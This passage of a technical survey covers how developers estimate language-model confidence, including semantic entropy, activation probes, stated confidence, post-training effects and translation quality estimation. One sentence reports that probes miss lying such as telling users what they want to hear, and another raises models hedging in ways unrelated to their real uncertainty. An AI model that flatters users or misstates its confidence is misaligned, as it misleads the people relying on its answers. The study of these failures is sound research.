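P(True) avoids the problem of wording because the model judges the finished answer as a whole. The developer gives the model the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "true", which the developer can read without generating any text.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a more elaborate version. The prompt also listed other answers the model had given to the same question, for comparison, and up to 20 solved examples. The method therefore takes about as much computation as repeated answering and requires some questions with known answers. The AUROC averaged 0.698 over 30 combinations of model and question set. It seemed to improve with model size, and the models date from 2023, so newer ones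 may do better.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

If a model doesn't know an answer, it will often give a different one each time. The difficulty is deciding what counts as different, since "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues developed, deals with this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times (ten in their experiments), with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
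2. Another language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability $P(c)$ of a group is its share of the answers:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Suppose the chatbot answers the question about the bridge ten times, each time in different words. Six answers say 1931, three say 1928 and one says 1934. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. If all ten had said 1931, it would be 0. Entropy calculated over exact wordings would be ln 10 = 2.30 in both cases.

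The 0.90 describes the question, so it is the same whether the user sees 1931 or 1934. The share of answers that agree with the one shown is more useful for estimating that answer's quality. This share is 60% for 1931 and 10% for 1934.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the same 30 combinations, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. A simpler version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models that developers can reach only through a company's interface. It did about as well as a version that also uses token probabilities. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested several signals on Apple's on-device model, and only agreement among five answers worked robustly for both trivia and maths problems.

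The method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and flagged the correct date as doubtful.

### Probes and new kinds of question

To build a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and saves the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the answer. Each set of activations is a list of numbers $h$, which she labels right or wrong. She then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

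$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. At that point the estimate costs one small calculation per answer. The target doesn't have to be correctness: *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, which avoids generating ten answers every time.

A probe can even work before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken just after the model had read a trivia question. These probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, in three model families, and were better predictors than the models' stated confidence.

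How well a probe works on new material depends heavily on how that material differs from its training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines well-known probes that classify written statements as true or false from the activations of Llama 2 models. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on very different statements, about Spanish-to-English translation. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another was right just 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller. An accuracy of 7% on a yes-or-no task means that the probe found a strong pattern but applied it backwards. It probably learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which fits the true statements in the first set and the false statements in the second.

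*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar mix of results with Llama 3.3. Probes generalized well across five types of truth but failed to detect some kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every one. This is encouraging for developers who know what their users will ask, but detecting a lie is a different task from detecting an honest mistake.

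A probe may also have learned to recognise hard questions, which doesn't require activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Predicting correctness from question features and token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.681, and using activations alone gave 0.683. Adding activations to the question features and token probabilities raised the AUROC by only about 0.05. Evaluations of probes should include this comparison, because question features and token probabilities might be enough.

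### What post-training does to these signals

As the multiple-choice test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed, post-training makes models more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format adds to the damage. The smaller Llama model shows both effects:

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| After post-training | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
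| After post-training, in chat format | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |

The Brier score gets worse even though the model answers more questions correctly. These figures are calculated from the probabilities of all four options in each question, including those the model did not choose.

P(True) suffers as well. Its calibration error in the largest Llama model went from 0.027 before post-training to 0.113 afterwards in chat format. In the smallest Gemma model it went from 0.021 to 0.655, which makes the number useless as a probability. (Models also give an answer a higher P(True) when it appears as their own than when a user proposes it.)

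*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models start out so well calibrated. Suppose that whenever 70% of a base model's answers to a question agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of the majority answer. Training on next-token prediction penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, and long training should make any improvement that is easy to learn. The argument assumes that the model can predict how its answers to the question will be distributed before it generates them.

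They tested this by sampling 50 answers per question and using the share of the most common one as confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family, the version trained only on example conversations, with the same penalty as base training, stayed fairly well calibrated. Further training on preferences, which rewards the model for favouring the better of two answers, made calibration much worse. This fits the theory, since preference training doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

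Confident wrong answers do users the most damage. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Llama 3.1 8B gave 38 such answers before post-training and 596 after, and across the five pairs the count rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because the counts for some models differ considerably between the paper's experiments. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in this test, although it rose on the multiple-choice questions. This drop is far too small to explain the increase in confident errors.

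### The same wrong answer every time

Huang and colleagues then took the questions that the post-trained models had answered confidently but wrongly, and asked each one ten more times. In 68% of cases the models kept giving the same false answer. If the chatbot has learned a wrong year for the bridge from its training text, it may answer 1928 all ten times, with a high probability each time and a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover errors of this kind.

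Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested each method separately on these errors and on errors that varied, using four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

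| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse in semantic entropy's performance follows almost directly from how the errors were selected. If every repeated answer agrees, the entropy is at its minimum, and no right answer can score better. The other rows are more informative because the selection doesn't force a probe or P(True) to fail. Both get worse, but the probes keep a good part of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, even after moving from trivia to science or back.

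The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used as a comparison did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.687. It used only the final layer and was trained on 400 questions per set, while Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. A weak probe result may therefore be due as much to the probe's design and training as to the model's activations.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but the number of errors they repeated stayed level or rose. As models improve, checking whether their answers agree may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes. A different model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training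 and test questions came from the same set.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the right one stored.

### Reasoning models

Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer. This breaks the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, because the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. In their tests on maths problems, base models that reasoned step by step became underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 answers matched it. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on one set of maths problems and overconfident on another, so no single correction would fix both.

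Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually means comparing two models that differ in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

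$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and $n_a$ is how many of them gave the particular answer $a$. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them the same, $C$ is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. $C$ was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. In the smaller model it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition maths and from 0.65 to 0.77 on hard science questions with four options. $C$ was still higher when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase doesn't come from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving only the hardest.

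Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Users therefore see fewer errors, but agreement among repeated answers does less to rule out the errors that remain.

In the smaller model, final answers with high token probability were more likely than others to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on. A reasoning model has usually written its conclusion before it states its final answer, so the answer's tokens mostly repeat earlier text. That could explain a weak link between probability and correctness, but not a reversed one. Whatever the cause, a probability threshold set with reasoning off could favour wrong answers when reasoning is on.

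Output length competes surprisingly well with more sophisticated signals on reasoning tasks. In Althoubi's experiments it reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. On Apple's on-device model it was no better than chance for trivia (0.51) but reached 0.68 for maths problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested two probes on the harder task of finding the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong. A simple rule based on length beat both probes in all 20 runs, even though about two thirds of the test cases came from chains of reasoning used to train one of them.

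## Asking the model to say how confident it is

The person asking about the bridge can type "How sure are you?" even though she can't see token probabilities and is unlikely to ask ten times and compare the answers. Developers can ask any model the same question, including models that companies offer only through an interface.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarise later work. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models gave meaningful estimates when simply asked for a probability. Xiong and colleagues, in a paper finalised in 2024, compared many prompts and found that models often gave confidence ratings that were too high, though more capable models did better. These findings are about models from 2023 and earlier.

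### Ways of asking

Most researchers ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt in Confidence Bench adds that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means guessing among four options, so the number stands for a chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also asks how likely the answer is to be correct, but it explains 70 as "moderately confident", which is much vaguer.

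When models rate their confidence on a scale with a hundred steps, they keep returning to the same few values. Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20, after accounting for the model's accuracy. Sharply narrowing the range made the separation worse, and models still preferred round numbers when the scale had unusual end points.

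The scale can also consist of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. The wording of the request also affects the estimates. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the request that changed the scale, replaced "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", or asked for a phrase. Its stability score for the estimates was 0.913 under these changes, compared with 0.986 when only the prompt for the answer changed.

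*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats for expressing confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, they would rank the responses similarly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

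Under the scoring rule, a model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet the model passed 27% of the time when it had stated a confidence of 90 or more, which conflicts with that stated confidence. The correlation is low partly because 87% of the stated confidences were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare. Even so, a calibration result for one format can't be carried over to another.

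The developer also has to decide whether to ask for the model's confidence in the same reply as its answer, as in Confidence Bench, or in a separate request that shows the model the question and its finished answer, as in *Causal Evidence*. The separate request is close to P(True), except that the model writes out its confidence, so the developer doesn't need token probabilities.

If the model is asked for its confidence before it tries to answer, its estimate, like semantic entropy, describes the question rather than a particular answer. This makes the estimate more useful for deciding whether to send the question to a stronger model than for judging the answer a user sees.

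Finally, the developer can ask about several candidates. Tian and colleagues had models list alternative answers before scoring them. For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence that the model stated for option $i$. If it gives 0.9 to 1931, 0.5 to 1928 and 0.1 to 1934, dividing by the total of 1.5 lowers the confidence in 1931 from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that gives only a single number, such as 90%, doesn't have to make it consistent with the chance it would give to the alternatives.

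### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are about spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter require calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models, which date from 2025 and early 2026, answered every question three times.

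Brier scores ranged from 0.103 (best) to 0.367 (worst), and five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. The table compares each model's score with the score it would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
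| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly better Brier score. The difference disappears when the scores are rounded and is far smaller than the variation between runs. The two models differ more clearly in the last column, where Opus's confidence reduced its score by 44% relative to the constant and Gemini's by 28%. The human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, had the largest reduction, about half, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

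Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent and had by far the worst score. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high, at 0.121.

Two features of the design probably make the models look better than they are. First, a model can earn part of its score by recognising types of question that are unknowable and stating 25%, without any insight into its own memory. Second, some models, mainly from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family, refused to quote from copyrighted books. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%.

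### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running the study, which guards against picking the most striking result afterwards. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

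The nine-point gap includes errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

To vary difficulty and nothing else, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance for a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$:

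$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

$S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the chance of success rose by 82. Assuming a straight line between these two results, stated confidence would be too high when the chance of success is below about 66% and too low when it is above that.

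Any estimator whose confidence varies less than its accuracy will show this pattern, so vanity or a wish to please isn't needed to explain it. An average like "overconfident by 9 points" therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and adding more easy questions would shrink the figure or turn it negative.

Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, although their guesses were hardly more accurate:

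| | Average chance that the guess was right | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Correlation of stated with actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, while the average was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. The reasoning models were mostly newer and larger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

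The overall averages are limited because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model had written something like "maybe", though a user might have found those replies helpful.

The hard-easy effect can also make a change in question format look like a gain in self-knowledge. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave GPT-4o more than 4,000 short factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.45 without answer options and 0.037 with four options. But the options also raised its accuracy from 35% to 73%, so the model may have stated much the same confidence in both cases, with its accuracy closer to that confidence when it had options. The question about the bridge has no options, so it belongs to the harder group.

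### Results for models from the second half of 2026

Most published tests cover older models than the ones people use, but two cover recent ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on reading values from images of charts and tables. Each model's 102 answers came from 34 underlying questions.

| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
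| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

This looks like the hard-easy effect again. The quiz was easy for five models, four of which were underconfident. It was harder for one other model, which was overconfident by more than 13 points.

Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents for facts, with the relevant files hidden among irrelevant ones. On questions that required linking about five documents, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez writes that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. An audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on the automatic grader, so the claim about confidence needs to be retested with better grading.

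In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using calculus. In the test, run in August 2026, the model stated a probability for each conjecture before attempting it. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model settled nine of them, with proofs checked by computer, but its stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

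| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 0% |

The model's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher, the model solved four, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems but ignore the percentages themselves.

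The study may exaggerate how overconfident the model is in general. If the model's estimates are noisy, a list of problems with high estimates will contain many overestimates, and nobody knows how the model would have rated the problems left off the list. The AUROC is also uncertain because it depends on nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely linked problems.

AI laboratories' reports mostly leave out calibration, but some cover abstention, where a model declines to answer, which is a crude way of stating low confidence. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. These results show how readily the model answers, but not whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

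### Asking about each word of a translation

For the English speaker with the Spanish leaflet, the most helpful estimate would point to the words that are wrong. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether a model can do this when asked. They used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, in which WMT's graders had marked the errors. Then they asked each model about its own translations in five ways:

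- list the stretches of text it was not confident about
- rate each word from 0 to 1
- rate each word with one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain"
- rate each token from 0 to 1
- rate each token with one of the six labels

Every method except the first needs a separate request for each word or token. The researchers chose a cut-off for each numerical method using 100 translations per language, then tested it on another 534.

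The methods' average F1 for finding the wrong tokens ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 for random flagging on Aya and 0.06 on Llama. If precision and recall were both 0.17, about five out of six flags would be false alarms and about five out of six errors would go unflagged. Some of the false alarms may be real errors, because the WMT graders miss many. Labeling words was the best method for Llama, at 0.17, but the worst for Aya, at 0.10. The two methods based on internal signals, token probability and entropy, scored 0.12 to 0.13. Asking the model therefore worked about as well as using its internal signals, but neither approach was accurate enough for its flags to be shown to someone who can't read the translation.

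Labels were better calibrated than numbers, with an average word-level calibration error of 0.09 to 0.12 against 0.24 to 0.26. The numbers were also no more fine-grained in Aya's case, since nearly all its word ratings were multiples of 0.2, which gives effectively six levels, as many as the labels had. Entropy was the best calibrated, at 0.05 to 0.06. But the F1 for random flagging implies that only around 4% to 6% of the tokens were wrong, because flagging tokens at random as often as errors occur gives an F1 about equal to the error rate. A constant confidence of 95% would have had a calibration error of roughly 0.03, lower than any of the methods.

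Stated confidence and internal signals were almost uncorrelated. The highest average rank correlation was 0.17, and several were slightly negative. This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it seems, because two poor signals will barely correlate even if both respond to the same errors. If each has a correlation of 0.2 with correctness and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.04. Combining two signals is worth trying when they are about equally good and only weakly correlated.

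The results may not hold for current systems, because both models date from 2024. The researchers also deliberately didn't tell the models that the translations were their own.

### Why words and internal signals differ

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and its prediction is higher the further the activations lie along that direction.

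Both probes worked, but their directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that a model can hold good information about its chances of being right and still fail to use it when it states its confidence as a number.

The geometry alone doesn't prove this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular, so the result means the two directions are unrelated, not opposed. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated predictions. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the two predictions is $w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$, which can be nonzero even when $w_1^\top w_2 = 0$. Miao and Ungar checked for a broader overlap by comparing ten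 directions for each quantity, and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones.

Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They took the average difference in activations between prompts that led to high and low stated confidence, then added it to the activations while the model was stating its confidence. This raised Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting the difference lowered it to 23% on the same questions. They then chose the amount of steering for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. Calibration error on maths problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The experiment shows that the models' activations held better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence did, though a developer with this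 kind of access could simply show users the probe's estimate.

Miao and Ungar also compared asking a model only for its confidence with asking it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. When they asked only for confidence, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. With the combined request, the two directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination, which is a questionable name because their prompt asked for the rating first and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem was apparently enough to produce the effect. The larger models that Michael and colleagues tested reasoned before they stated a probability, and those built for reasoning were the best calibrated.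 A separate request for confidence seems worth trying with small models, but there is no good reason to avoid asking large models for their confidence after they reason.

Miao and Ungar cite work by Seo and colleagues, who trace overconfidence to confidence statements that depend too little on the answer the model has just given. Such a model would be about as confident after answering 1934 as after answering 1931. Other explanations of overconfidence could also be true.

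### More text, or a report of the model's own uncertainty

In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a language model learns how people talk about confidence, which is different from learning how often such statements turn out to be correct. They write that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". All three have ties to Duo Dimensio, which promotes models trained directly on numerical records as the alternative to language models.

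Some of the evidence fits the account given by Vandeventer and colleagues. Models favour the same round numbers as people, give estimates that cluster around 90%, and change their estimates with the format of the question. But the argument that stated confidence is only generated text would apply equally to the answer "1931", which may well be correct. Whether stated confidence carries information has to be measured, and its correlation of 0.94 with actual chances on LifeEval is hard to explain as borrowed phrasing. Vandeventer and colleagues are more convincing when they say that calibration has to come from outside, through tests on questions with known answers, since a model that states 90% confidence is not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

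Yona and colleagues propose a different standard, called faithful uncertainty. A model meets it if the confidence in its wording matches its intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A faithful chatbot that answers 1931 in six of ten attempts would say "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure". If it answered 1931 all ten times, it would leave out the hedge.

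They argue that this goal is easier to reach than knowing what is true, because the model already contains everything it needs. It is also easier to check, because a developer can compare the model's wording with its repeated answers to the same question, without an answer key. Finally, it keeps correct answers that a strict threshold would discard, because the model can hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them.

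Yona and colleagues redefine hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged wrong answer no longer counts as one. This doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers users see, and it helps only if users interpret hedges as intended. Models might also learn to hedge in ways that don't reflect their actual uncertainty, for example whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for tests that change a model's internal state and check whether its wording changes to match.

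Errors that a model repeats every time are a harder problem, because wording that faithfully reflects the model's confidence will then be confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. Post-training makes confident errors more common, and faithful wording would convey that unwarranted certainty to the user.

Faithful confidence matches how likely the model is to repeat its answer, while calibrated confidence matches how likely the answer is to be right. A model that is often wrong can still accurately report that it would probably give the same answer again. Testing calibration requires known answers. Most users will take a statement of confidence to mean that the answer is probably right, even when the developer has only checked whether it reflects the model's consistency.

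## Reference-free quality estimation in machine translation and the WMT results

The English speaker with the Spanish leaflet can give the English source and the Spanish translation to a separate estimator instead of relying on the translation system to assess its own output. Many translation researchers have taken this approach, partly because years of WMT competitions have produced a large supply of human grades for training estimators.

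### How developers build a separate estimator

COMETKiwi was among the best reference-free estimators at WMT in 2022, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It produces a score in three steps:

1. The software joins the source and the translation into one text.
2. A multilingual network called InfoXLM processes the joined text and turns it into a list of numbers. Because it processes both parts together, it can relate each word of the translation to each word of the source.
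3. A small final layer converts the numbers into a single score.

Developers train the network by adjusting it until its scores come close to human ones. According to Lavie and colleagues, COMETKiwi was trained on grades collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on another set of graded translations. A related model, COMET-22, was trained on the same data but also uses a reference translation.

Training of this kind usually minimises the average squared error, which has a side effect. Suppose graders would give translations like this one an average score of $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If $h$ is the human score, the expected error of a prediction $g$ is

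$$E[(h-g)^2] = (g-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The best prediction is therefore the average of the possible scores, weighted by how likely each one is. If a translation seems equally likely to be perfect (100 points) or to reverse the meaning (20 points), the network should predict 60, even though no grader would give it that score. For a language that the network can barely process, the best prediction is close to the average score for that language. This probably explains why Lavie and colleagues found that trained estimators tend to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages, which have little text to learn from. A good translation into such a language can get a low score just because most translations into it are bad.

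Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built MetricX-25 by adapting a general language model, Google's open model Gemma 3, to return a score instead of text. They trained it on WMT grades from 2015 to 2023 in two stages. The first stage used scores rescaled to a common average and spread, which show whether a translation is better than average but not how good the average is. The second used raw scores and MQM error penalties, which restore that information. Each training example includes a label for the grading scheme its score comes from. MetricX-25 works with or without a reference.

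Juraska and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to create GemSpanEval, which predicts the error spans in a translation and the severity and category of each error. The older xCOMET models return both error spans and an overall score.

A prompted judge is a general language model that grades a translation when prompted with the source and the translation. It needs no training on human grades. Kocmi and Federmann introduced the best-known prompted judge, GEMBA, in 2023. Prompts vary a lot. One WMT25 entry had Gemma 3 give seven scores from 0 to 10, for qualities such as accuracy and fluency, before an overall score from 0 to 100.

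| Estimator | Underlying model | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | InfoXLM | Human scores | A score |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 (12B) | Human scores and MQM penalties | A score |
| GemSpanEval | Gemma 3 | WMT data with marked errors | Error spans, severities and categories |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini | No translation grades, only a prompt | A score |

### Results up to 2024

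By 2023, estimators that didn't use a reference were almost as accurate as those that did. At WMT23, xCOMET came first with an average correlation of 0.825 with references, and its reference-free version reached 0.808. A version of GEMBA that looks for MQM errors scored 0.802. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and had been a standard measure for two decades, scored 0.696.

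Trained estimators stayed ahead in 2024, even on translations by large language models. But that year's competition covered only three language pairs.

### WMT25: good at ranking systems, poor at judging segments

WMT25 had 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts, divided into segments of several sentences. The organisers chose hard texts using a program that predicts translation difficulty. Professional translators supplied reference translations for 14 pairs.

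The organisers compared 48 estimators: nine baselines, 27 entries from participants and 12 general models that the organisers prompted themselves. The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs with references. It uses soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for segments, both described earlier.

| Estimator | Uses a reference | Systems | Segments |
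|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, prompted | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
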